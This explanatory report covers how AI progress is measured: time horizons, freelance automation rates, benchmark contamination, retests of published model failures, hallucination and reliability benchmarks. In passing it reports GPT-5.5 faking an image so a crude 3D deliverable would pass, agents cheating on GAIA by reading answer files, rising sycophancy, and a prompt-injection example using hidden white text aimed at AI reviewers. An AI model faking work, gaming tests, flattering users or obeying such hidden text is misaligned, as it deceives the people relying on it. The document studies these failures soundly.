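METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress in human working time, which is easier to interpret than a benchmark score. It records how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's January 2026 table gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, though METR later lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. In May 2026 it reported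 at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure longer horizons.

A model with a 16-hour time horizon in software may have a different horizon in other domains. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR estimated horizons from other benchmarks and found them much shorter for operating a computer through its screen than for programming or mathematics. Models have since become far better at using computers. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scores 89.3 percent on part of OSWorld 2.1, a test of computer use.

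The measure fails for some kinds of work because it assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* found that, across a varied set of freelance projects, success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer. Current models can finish in minutes some programming or digital art that would take a person hours, but they cannot transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a professional can do quickly. An estimate of how many hours of work the next model can handle is therefore of little use to an employer with similarly mixed tasks.

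### Two uneven series: reading charts and paid remote work

A leading model was recently far behind at reading charts. Anthropic's scores on Chartography, without tools, rose from 44.8 percent with Fable 5.1 to 64.4 with Opus 5.5 and 73.4 with Fable 5.2. All three models came out between September and mid-November 2026. The best models now score almost the same, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 72.5 and GPT-6 Astra at 71.0. They still fail on more than a quarter of the test, and the scores alone don't show whether they have reached a common limit or have just caught up with each other.

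The freelance projects come from the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika (2025) introduced in *Remote Labor Index* to find out whether high scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning translate into paid work. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it contains 240 real projects from 23 freelance fields, including architecture, game development and video animation, which represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work. Human judges compare the AI's work on each project with a paid professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

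| Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch (October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The Center for AI Safety published the figures up to Fable 5, and the last three are Anthropic's own. The project counts follow from the rates, assuming each model attempted all 240 projects.

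No model in the series did worse than the one before it, but the gains vary greatly. Fable 5.1 completed five more projects than Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 completed 56 more than Fable 5.1. A client whose project Fable 5 had failed would probably have been disappointed by the next version and might well have been satisfied by the one after. Small differences between low scores mean little. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports the Center's results, in which Gemini 3 Pro completed three projects (1.25 percent) and the older Grok 4 completed five (2.08 percent).

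Part of the rise also comes from the harness. For Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Center for AI Safety provided a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised each draft until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. The Center did not report results for the earlier models under the same conditions, so nobody can say how much of the increase from 4.2 to 15.8 percent is due to the models themselves.

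Epoch has also tested models on its own employees' work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. When Hong tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, none reached the standard Epoch expects of an employee, even though Fable 5.2 had more than doubled its predecessor's automation rate on freelance projects.

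Models' remaining weaknesses may also be getting harder to test. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, calls the model "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual computer work. He thinks its unevenness no longer consists of simple errors or hallucinations, which makes the remaining gaps harder to describe. Writing a scoring rule for poor judgement in a business plan is much harder than counting wrong answers.

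### Contamination, targeted training and faulty tests

Scores can rise without the underlying skill improving as much. A model's training data may include the test questions or their answers, which researchers call contamination, or its developer may have trained it on tasks chosen to resemble the test. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do more of this targeted training than other developers do. Faulty tests also distort scores, often by marking correct answers as wrong.

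SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test of AI programming, contains 500 bugs and feature requests from real open-source projects, and automated tests check each solution. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of them, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems.

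These faults matter most for high scores. Those 82 tasks make up about 16 percent of the benchmark, so a model that solved every task properly could score as low as 84 percent. Gains above that level may partly come from models remembering the exact solutions the tests demand. The faults matter much less for a rise from, say, 20 to 60 percent. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of programming ability, and in September 2026 Epoch labelled it "Flawed". Epoch labels the Remote Labor Index "Not enough info".

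One way to check for contamination is to test a model on questions written after its training ended. *GPT-6 Astra*, an article by the Italian software company noze, points out such a comparison in OpenAI's own results. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, but 39 percent on a version made from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. Familiarity with the old material could explain the gap, but the new version may also be harder, since OpenAI built it because the old one no longer separated models. The other common precaution is to keep questions secret. Artificial Analysis raised the share of private tests in its index from 20 to 45 percent during its September revisions, according to TRT Haber.

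Automated grading can also exaggerate progress, even when the tasks are sound and the model has never seen them. The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human judges with an AI agent that opened each delivered project and decided whether a client would accept it. The team adjusted the agent until its overall acceptance rate on four earlier models matched the human rate of about 3 percent. On newer models, the agent accepted far too many projects. It accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's, when human judges accepted 6.25 percent, and 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's, when they accepted 8.3 percent. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, while the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. To notice this, a judge had to open and inspect the 3D file, and current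 agents are poor at operating that kind of software.

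## Retests of published failures on newer models

Researchers can check whether newer models still have a particular failure by repeating the test that first documented it, since benchmark averages do not show this. Queen and Zou did so for 50 published findings. Their study covers several years of releases, so it cannot test directly whether the next release will fix a failure.

### Fifty findings and twenty models

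Other researchers had published the 50 findings between late 2022 and late 2025, according to UA.News. All were widely cited, and they range from arithmetic mistakes to cultural bias. Eight developers released the 20 newer models between July 2024 and September 2026. The models varied in size and included both open-weight and closed ones.

Queen and Zou ran each finding's original set-up on these models and fitted a trend line to show how the effect changed with release date. They then divided the trend line's value for 30 September 2026 by the effect in the original paper to get the relative effect size, *e*. A value of 1 means the effect is as strong as when it was published, and 0 means it has disappeared. For example, if a paper reported that models made a certain mistake 40 percent of the time and the trend line's value is 10 percent, *e* is 0.25.

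| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired (*e* of 0.2 or less) | 22 | Miscounting letters, getting arithmetic wrong in bases other than ten, overlooking facts in the middle of a long text |
| Weakened | 17 | The reversal curse, trouble with questions that require linking two facts, a preference for longer answers when judging |
| Persists | 8 | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 | Praising what the user prefers, favouring its own writing when judging, producing uneven "random" numbers |

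Most of the failures that newer models no longer show are mistakes that can be checked against a right answer, while most of those that persisted or grew stronger involve models' preferences and judgments. One of the longest-lived, a tendency to describe Black women as "resilient" disproportionately often, lasted more than three years, according to UA.News.

Even if the 50 findings were a random sample of all published failures, the true share of expired ones could plausibly be anywhere from 31 to 58 percent. The shares for single topics are less certain still. Of the findings on reasoning, 5 of 9 expired, as did 6 of the 11 on deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 11 of the other 30. A different verdict on just one reasoning finding would change that topic's share by 11 percentage points.

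### Similar failures with different verdicts

Failures that sound alike often received different verdicts.

| Kind of failure | Expired | Did not expire |
|---|---|---|
| Giving in to the user | Abandoning a correct answer when challenged | Praise that follows the user's preference (strengthened) |
| Making things up | Citing works that don't exist | Inventing names of software packages (weakened) |
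| Favouring AI writing | Preferring AI-written abstracts | Favouring its own writing when judging (strengthened) |
| Losing track of a long input | Overlooking facts in the middle of a long text | Mishandling instructions spread over several messages (weakened) |

A model can get better at defending a correct sum when a user wrongly disputes it, yet flatter users more when they share a poem and say how proud they are of it, because no response to the poem is plainly wrong. Someone who read only that models no longer give up correct answers might conclude that they had stopped being sycophantic.

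The two findings on AI writing can both be true, because a model can favour its own writing without favouring AI writing in general. On the trend line, the old preference for AI-written abstracts has reversed. According to UA.News, however, models now favour their own texts over those of other models and people more strongly than before. This self-preference also matters for testing, since researchers often use models to grade other models' work.

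Security failures became less frequent in newer models but did not disappear. They include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a text the model will read. A well-known example, which Turner mentions, is adding white text on a white background to a scientific paper, instructing an AI reviewer to recommend it. A lower average failure rate is less reassuring here than in arithmetic, because an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

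### The case of the invented citations

In 2023 Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and tried to find every work it cited. Fifty-five percent of the works did not exist. Queen and Zou examined this finding in more detail by sending the same prompts to GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. These models rarely invented a citation, though some other models still invent them. Turner reads the results as showing that the best current models invent no citations or almost none.

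The verdict "expired" alone would not have established this. If the effect is the share of invented citations, a drop from 55 percent to 11 percent, one fifth of the original, is already enough for a finding to count as expired. The next table gives the chance that a list of 20 references contains at least one invented work, assuming that each reference is equally likely to be fake.

| Invented citations | *e* | Chance of at least one in a list of 20 |
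|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1 | Almost 100% |
| 11% | 0.2 | 90% |
| 1% | 0.02 | 18% |
| 0.1% | 0.002 | 2% |

At the cut-off, nine in ten reference lists would contain a fake, so a student would still have to check every reference. At 0.1 percent, many people would reasonably stop checking. Both rates get the same verdict, so anyone deciding whether to rely on a model needs to know the actual rate.

The improvement was not steady either. Nature's *Can researchers stop AI making up citations?* (2025) reported that newer reasoning models tended to hallucinate more than their predecessors. GPT-5 was an exception. OpenAI said the model invented fewer citations, and it beat its predecessors on a benchmark for answers that cite sources.

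A different test gave much worse results for a somewhat older model. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a benchmark from researchers in Switzerland and Germany that puts questions to a model over three turns of conversation. The researchers checked whether each cited source existed and also whether it supported the claim. These are the error rates for Claude Opus 4.5 on research questions:

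| Error | Without web search | With web search | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or non-existent reference | 38.6% | 7% | 18% |
| Content the source does not support | 83.9% | 29.5% | 35% |

By Queen and Zou's standard, web search would have made the reference errors "expire" with no change to the model. It would only have reduced the other problem, which is citing real papers that don't say what the model claims. Those errors are also harder to catch, because a quick search will confirm that the paper exists. The low rates for GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 therefore do not mean that their literature reviews are accurate.

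### More fake references in print

Fabricated references have become more common in published papers even as the newest models have nearly stopped producing them. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* describes an audit in *The Lancet* by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues, who checked 97.1 million references in 2.47 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. They counted a reference as fabricated if its title appeared in none of four large databases.

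The team found 4,046 fabricated references, or about one in 24,000. The rate stayed at about four per 10,000 papers throughout 2023, began to climb in mid-2024, and reached 56.9 per 10,000 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Fabricated references were concentrated in certain papers. In one urology paper, 18 of the 30 references checked were invented. Review articles, which often inform clinical guidelines, had a 57 percent higher rate than other papers.

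Topaz and his colleagues suspect that language models caused the rise in fake references, but they don't rule out other causes, such as more activity by paper mills, businesses that mass-produce fraudulent papers. Even if language models are mostly responsible, the rise is compatible with the retest, because the number of fake references depends on how many authors use AI and which models they use, as well as on how often each model invents references. If a model's error rate falls by 90 percent while its use grows twentyfold, the number of errors doubles. UA.News reports that Topaz points to wider use of language models, including older ones.

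Papers typically appear 100 to 200 days after submission, so most of those published in early 2026 were written in 2025 or earlier. The audit therefore cannot show whether the models of 2026 have reduced the problem, but it does show that the damage from a failure can keep growing for years after developers start to fix it.

### How long a finding lasts

Two similar figures for how long findings last measure different things. Queen and Zou write that within 15 months of publication, most of the findings "either no longer held or showed substantially diminished effects". That includes findings that had only weakened. UA.News, summarising a report in *Nature*, gives an average of about 16 months for the findings that had mostly disappeared.

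A typical failure does not necessarily disappear in 15 or 16 months. Both figures are averages over expired findings, so they leave out the 28 that have not expired, which include the ones that will last longest. Suppose researchers publish ten failures on the same day. Four disappear after 8, 12, 20 and 24 months, and the other six are still there after three years. The average lifetime of the expired failures is 16 months, but a failure picked at random from the ten had only a 40 percent chance of disappearing within three years.

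A Russian news report, Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, suggests that Queen and Zou's findings follow a similar pattern. According to its chart, about 60 percent of the described flaws are still noticeable in new models two years after publication. The report credits the chart to Claude Opus 5.5, so the number is weak evidence by itself, but it fits with 28 of the 50 findings not having expired.

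A finding's lifetime begins when the paper appears, and the model it describes may already be old by then. The journal received Turner's example, the April 2026 study based on GPT-4o, in December 2025, when GPT-4o was already well over a year old. If newer models no longer had the weakness by then, the finding would have been out of date before it appeared in the journal.

This may explain why the shortest-lived failure in the study disappeared so quickly. UA.News reports that models stopped overcomplicating simple arithmetic about six weeks after researchers described the problem. That is very little time for a developer to read a paper and then retrain, test and release a model, so the developers had probably started on the problem already or solved it by accident while improving something else.

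The dates are also less certain for the oldest findings. The earliest papers came out in late 2022, but the oldest of the 20 models dates from July 2024, about 20 months later. If an effect from those papers disappeared within a year, none of the 20 models existed yet, so the date has to come from the fitted line.

### Reasons to expect slower progress on other failures

Finlayson's point in Axios that companies work on problems people have observed is relevant here because these findings are so well known. At least one developer, OpenAI, was working on a failure from the list, since it announced that GPT-5 invents fewer citations.

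The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus argues that companies use large numbers of people to fix each new failure as it arises, without fixing the underlying cause. On the day the United States removed Nicolás Maduro from Venezuela, ChatGPT told an editor at *Wired* that this had not happened. Marcus tried it himself a few hours later and wrote in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that OpenAI had "apparently already patched this particular problem". His evidence here is a brief experiment of his own, and ChatGPT may instead have answered correctly because its search tool could find more news reports by then.

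Marcus's explanation also fits some of Queen and Zou's findings better than others. Patching individual questions could fix a model's count of the letters in "strawberry", but it could hardly teach a model to find an arbitrary fact in the middle of a long document. Fame alone isn't enough to get a failure fixed either, because all 50 findings were widely cited and 28 of them have not expired. A fairer test would compare famous failures with obscure ones of the same age and kind. Until then, 44 percent is an optimistic estimate of the chance that newer models have solved an unpublished problem.

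Reusing the original prompts allows an exact comparison with the old paper, but those prompts have been public for years, so newer models may have been trained on them. Changing the words in the letter-counting prompts or the topics of the literature reviews would show whether the improvement extends beyond the published examples.

Published effects also tend to shrink when researchers repeat the test, even on the same model. Suppose many teams measure a bias whose true size is 10 percentage points, their measurements are typically off by about 5 points, and journals accept only results above 15. The published results will average about 17.6 points. A careful retest of the same model would find about 10 points and give an *e* of 0.57, which looks like progress even though the model has not changed.

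This is a bigger problem for the 17 weakened findings than for the 22 expired ones. To reach an *e* of 0.2 without any real improvement, the original paper would have had to report an effect five times too large. The finding on invented citations is especially safe, since chance would not turn a rate near zero into 55 percent. Queen and Zou did include reproduction checks. The most informative check is rerunning the original model, but this is impossible for some findings because developers often withdraw old models.

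### What the trend line hides

A trend line for a group of models may not describe the one a buyer chooses. Queen and Zou acknowledge that a finding can expire even if the effect remains strong in some models. If nine models invent 2 percent of their citations and a tenth invents 60 percent, the average is 7.8 percent, well below the cut-off of 11 percent. A company using the tenth model would still get a higher share of invented citations than ChatGPT's users did in 2023.

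The line can also mislead in the other direction. If the small models in the group still make a mistake that the largest ones no longer make, the finding may count as weakened even though it has disappeared from the best products.

The line also doesn't follow any single developer's releases. The twenty models come from eight developers, an average of two or three each, which is too few to tell how often a failure survives one upgrade and disappears with the next. The findings that have not expired show that many failures have lasted through several rounds of releases across the industry, so the next model can't be counted on to fix any given failure. But 39 of the 50 effects have expired or weakened, so it would also be wrong to assume that a failure documented in 2023 is still as strong as it was then.

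The study has not been peer reviewed. Review might catch errors in the fitted lines or in the choice of findings, though Turner argues that months of it would probably have made the results stale before they appeared. Other researchers should therefore check the individual verdicts before anyone relies on them.

### Two retests of a single problem

In a smaller study, Laban's team retested newer models on tasks spread over several messages. Performance dropped by 33 percent, compared with 39 percent for earlier models, so about 85 percent of the original effect remained. According to The Decoder, the tests covered six kinds of task, including programming, mathematics and summarising. The biggest improvement was in Python programming, where some models lost only 10 to 20 percent.

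The simulated users in that experiment were simple, and Laban suspects that real conversations go worse because people change their minds halfway through. As a workaround, the researchers recommend asking the model to summarise all the requests so far and pasting the summary into a new chat.

The other retest compares two models that ChatGPT used a year apart. Mesut Cicek of Washington State University and his colleagues collected 719 hypotheses from business research papers and asked ChatGPT whether the research supported each one. They asked every question ten times. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists are rethinking how much we can trust ChatGPT* gives the results:

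| | GPT-3.5, mid-2024 | GPT-5 mini, mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 76.5% | 80% |
| Hypotheses answered correctly all ten times | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Unsupported hypotheses correctly identified | 13.6% | 16.4% |

The overall accuracy makes both models look better than they were. GPT-5 mini got 80 percent of all answers right but recognised only 16.4 percent of the unsupported hypotheses, so at least 76 percent of the hypotheses must have been supported. A program that answered "yes" to every question would therefore have scored at least 76 percent, about the same as GPT-3.5 and at most four points below GPT-5 mini.

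GPT-5 mini was a small model, and newer models have been coming out for more than a year, so these figures do not describe the best current systems. But they show that accuracy can improve by a statistically significant amount while the main problem barely changes. The share of unsupported hypotheses that ChatGPT wrongly accepted fell only from 86.4 to 83.6 percent, an *e* of 0.97 on Queen and Zou's scale.

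## Repeated-run tests of reliability and factual accuracy

The difference in reliability between two equally accurate models becomes clearer the more often they repeat a task. Suppose one model has an 80 percent chance of success on every task, and each run is independent. Its chance of succeeding in all five of five runs on the same task is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. If another model always solves the same 80 percent of tasks and never solves the rest, its chance of five successes on a randomly chosen task is still 80 percent.

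Researchers use two measures to compare models over repeated runs. Pass@k is the share of tasks on which at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the share on which all k runs succeed. If runs are independent and each succeeds on a given task with probability p, the expected values for that task are 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ for pass@k and pᵏ for pass^k.

| Runs (k) | Pass@k, 80% chance on every task | Pass^k, 80% chance on every task | Either measure, 80% of tasks always solved |
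|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 96% | 64% | 80% |
| 5 | almost 100% | 33% | 80% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 11% | 80% |

Pass@k is useful when someone can easily check each attempt. A programmer with good automated tests can run an agent five times and keep a version that passes. An airline that lets an agent issue refunds without review needs a high pass^k, because every failed run reaches a customer. A new model can raise one measure far more than the other. If the success rate on a task rises from 20 percent with the old model to 50 percent with the new one, pass@5 rises from 67 to 97 percent, but pass^5 rises only from nearly zero to 3 percent.

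Most published scores show neither. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis scores one test, a set of 80 data-analysis tasks, by pass^5. It generally reports pass@1, the average success rate over all runs, even for tests it runs three or five times.

In Cicek's test of ChatGPT, the small model GPT-5 mini had 80 percent accuracy and was right in all ten runs on 72.9 percent of the hypotheses. If its mistakes had been independent and evenly spread, that figure would have been 11 percent. The model was therefore mostly wrong about the same hypotheses each time, so a user who repeated a question to check a wrong answer would usually have got the same mistake again.

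### Twelve measures of an agent's reliability

Pass^k measures how often an agent succeeds in all repeated runs of a task, but not whether it warns the user before it fails or how much damage a failure does. Rabanser and colleagues cover such questions with twelve metrics, grouped into four dimensions taken from safety practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing.

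| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much of its success rate an agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or a user rewords the request |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate (calibration), whether it is higher for successes than for failures (discrimination), and a score that combines the two |
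| Safety | How often an agent breaks a rule, such as charging the wrong amount, and how serious the violations are |

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant that can browse the web and handle files. In τ-bench, agents deal with simulated airline customers who want refunds or changed bookings. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

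Each agent attempted every task five times. Where possible, the researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks words, to zero. Results still varied because hardware rounding can change with server load. The researchers also gave the agents five rewordings of each task and made tools fail with a probability of 20 percent. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was.

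Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones. The researchers measure discrimination by pairing each success with each failure and calculating the fraction of pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

The difference between calibration and discrimination matters to anyone who hopes to check only the doubtful answers. An agent that succeeds on 80 percent of its tasks and always claims to be 80 percent sure is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which results to check. Better calibration therefore reduces checking only if discrimination is also good.

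Most agents cope well with failed tools and changed data formats, but many still do worse when a user words a request differently. Agents tend to choose similar actions across runs but in a different order, and their costs vary widely, especially on GAIA. The newest models break fewer rules on τ-bench, where wrong charges and refunds are still the most common violation.

### How small are the gains?

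Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall score between 0 and 1. They leave safety out because an average would hide a rare disaster. They find that reliability has improved little, with almost no gain on GAIA and a moderate gain on τ-bench.

The project's website, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, lists accuracy scores from 16.7 to 80.0 percent across the 15 agents, and overall reliability scores from 0.69 to 0.87. The difference in reliability may look small, but it could also be seen as a large improvement, since the best agent is less than half as far from a perfect score as the worst.

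However, about three quarters of the gap between those two agents comes from predictability, and the metric for predictability partly measures accuracy. Based on the Brier score, it is 1 minus the average squared difference between an agent's confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that always claimed to be certain of success would get a score equal to its accuracy. The most accurate agent on the tracker, at 80.0 percent, scores 0.81, barely above the 0.80 it would get by always claiming certainty. Its discrimination score is 0.54, close to guessing. The best and worst agents differ much less in consistency (0.82 against 0.72) and robustness (0.94 against 0.92), which supports the conclusion that reliability has lagged.

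The tracker also describes outcome consistency as low, which is truer of some agents than others. The most accurate agent scores 0.85 on that metric. Given its accuracy, this implies it would succeed twice in a row on about 75 percent of tasks, compared with 64 percent if it had an 80 percent chance of success on every task. Most of its failures are therefore on tasks it fails repeatedly. An agent with 50.3 percent accuracy scores only 0.55 and would succeed twice in a row on about 36 percent of tasks.

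Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, so their runs differ more. The consistency formula may also contribute, because it scores constant failure as highly as constant success. If a model's success rate on a task rises from 10 to 50 percent, its consistency score on that task falls from 0.64 to 0. An emerging capability will therefore often look unreliable by this measure, and a later model may become consistent as its success rate approaches 100 percent.

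### Corrections and newer agents

The consistency scores in an early version of the study were wrong. The formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five got the same score as one that succeeded three times. With the corrected formula, four successes out of five score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Four readers noticed the mistake independently.

The Princeton researchers also found that agents could cheat on GAIA by reading the answers in a file they could reach or finding copies online. Another bug made the agents fail every task with an Excel file. These faults distort measures of consistency as well as accuracy, because an agent tends to succeed every time if it can look up the answer and always fails if it can't open the file. The researchers fixed these problems before publishing their final results.

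The main finding held when GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 were added. All four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but their reliability improved much more slowly. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. In late November 2026 the tracker still had no results for Claude Opus 4.8 or for later models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the finding may not apply to the current generation.

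It also rests on only two benchmarks, each run with one harness. A single task makes up almost 4 percent of the total on τ-bench, and a different harness could change the results. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They also point out that the reliability a user needs depends on who checks the work. An agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks can be useful to a programmer who reviews its code, but it is not fit to run a customer-service desk alone.

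### Checking answers claim by claim

A written answer, unlike a booking, can be partly right, so *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) checks individual claims. The benchmark, which is the source of the earlier figures on Claude Opus 4.5's citations, has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and the model under test must cite a source for every factual claim.

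For law, research and medicine, an automated judge takes up to five claims from each answer and looks for the source cited for each one. It reads the full text where it can, including PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if its source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. In programming, where citations are rare, the judge marks the whole answer as a hallucination if the code installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist.

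| Average hallucination rate | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 71.8% | 58.8% |
| With reasoning | 64.8% | 53.8% |
| With reasoning and web search | not reported | 38.2% |

The hallucination rate fell 18 points, from 71.8 percent for GPT-5 without reasoning to 53.8 percent for GPT-5.2 with reasoning, but about 5 of those points came from turning reasoning on. Changing only the model version lowered the rate by 13 points without reasoning and 11 with it. GPT-5.2 did better in all four subjects in both settings. This is good evidence that an upgrade can reduce hallucination broadly, though more than half of GPT-5.2's output still failed the check without web search.

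The best system in the study, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had an average rate of 30.2 percent. Search cut its rate on medical questions from 85.6 to 29.2 percent and cut its rate on research questions by about as much, but its rate in programming rose from 25.7 to 29.0 percent. GPT-5.2 with reasoning did slightly worse on legal questions when it could search. Both models date from late 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

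More reasoning did not reliably help either. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 46.4 percent of its claims without reasoning, 28.8 percent with a little, 33.5 percent at the medium setting and 25.7 percent at the highest. Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7 and 46.2 percent at every setting. Fan and colleagues observe that models that reason more write longer, more detailed answers, which contain more claims that can be wrong.

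Errors also spread through a conversation. In the three subjects with citations, later answers contained more hallucinations than earlier ones, and between 3 and 20 percent of the wrong references in a model's first answer reappeared later. Sinha and colleagues found a similar effect when they planted wrong totals in a model's earlier turns. In programming, later answers contained fewer hallucinations, probably because follow-up questions tend to narrow the problem to something like fixing one function.

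On more than 120 claims from ten answers, the automated judge agreed with two human annotators 97 percent of the time about whether a reference was correct and 87.9 percent of the time about whether the source supported the claim. The annotators agreed with each other 92.5 percent of the time on the second question. An error of that size matters little for a fall of 13 points but could account for a difference of one or two points.

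### No single hallucination rate

These percentages apply only to questions as hard as HalluHard's. Fan and colleagues note that, even without web search, the GPT-5 models hallucinate only about 1 percent of the time on LongFact, an older test of long answers about topics that are well covered online. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, GPT-5 with reasoning and web search reaches 95.1 percent accuracy. A model's reported hallucination rate can therefore be 1 percent or 65 percent, depending on the test.

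Fan and colleagues also used 350 short questions to test when models abstain instead of guessing. Models were more likely to abstain when an artwork or research paper was made up than when it was real but obscure. The researchers attribute this to traces of obscure items in the training data, which are enough to prompt a guess but not enough to make it right. Testing only with invented names will therefore overstate how reliably a model abstains when it lacks the answer.

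A different test suggests that hallucination does not always decline with newer models. *HalluWorld* (2026) compares models' answers with a small artificial world in which the truth is known. On its 12 hardest settings, GPT-5.5 with reasoning hallucinated in 17.1 percent of cases on average, against 15.5 percent for o3, a model about a year older that itself hallucinated more than its predecessor, o1. Although the averages are close, the two models differed widely on some settings. GPT-5.5 did better on five, worse on five and the same on two, and on one its rate was 37.5 percent, against 13.7 percent for o3. The researchers chose these settings because several models did badly on them, so the results are weak evidence about easier settings.

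### Knowing more and guessing more

Most benchmarks score a wrong answer the same as an abstention, so a model that doesn't know an answer loses nothing by guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that separates wrong answers from abstentions. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities.

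Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, reports three figures, including accuracy and a net score. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The net score adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and ignores abstentions, on a scale from −100 to 100. Under this rule, a guess raises the expected score only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

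The hallucination rate is easier to misread. Its denominator includes only the questions that a model did not answer correctly:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

A model can therefore know more than its predecessor, give fewer wrong answers in total, and still have a higher hallucination rate. Here are two invented models that each answer 100 questions:

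| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40 | 70 |
| Wrong | 30 | 24 |
| No answer | 30 | 6 |
| Net score | 10 | 46 |
| Hallucination rate | 50% | 80% |

The newer model is the better choice for most purposes. Its high rate means only that it usually guesses when it doesn't know the answer. This matters most to users who ask about obscure subjects, because the model won't know the answers to a larger share of their questions.

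The lowest rates can be equally misleading. In later results from the original test, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, as having the lowest rate, 1 percent. A model can get a rate this low, however little it knows, by declining almost every question it can't answer, and a program that always replied "I don't know" would have a rate of zero.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that all but three of the models tested at its release gave more wrong answers than right ones. Higher accuracy did not ensure a lower hallucination rate. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the most accurate models, but they had more than three times the hallucination rate of Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, which had the lowest.

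Lexin Zhou and colleagues had reported a similar problem in *Nature* in 2024. They found that, among models up to GPT-4, larger versions with more post-training often gave wrong answers to questions that earlier versions had avoided. The pattern was still visible in newer models in April 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, at 57 percent, but a hallucination rate of 86 percent, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

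OpenAI's GPT-5.2 made fewer unsupported claims than GPT-5 on HalluHard. On AA-Omniscience, however, GPT-5.5's hallucination rate was no lower than GPT-5's, which was around 80 percent or higher.

### From 86 percent to 11 percent

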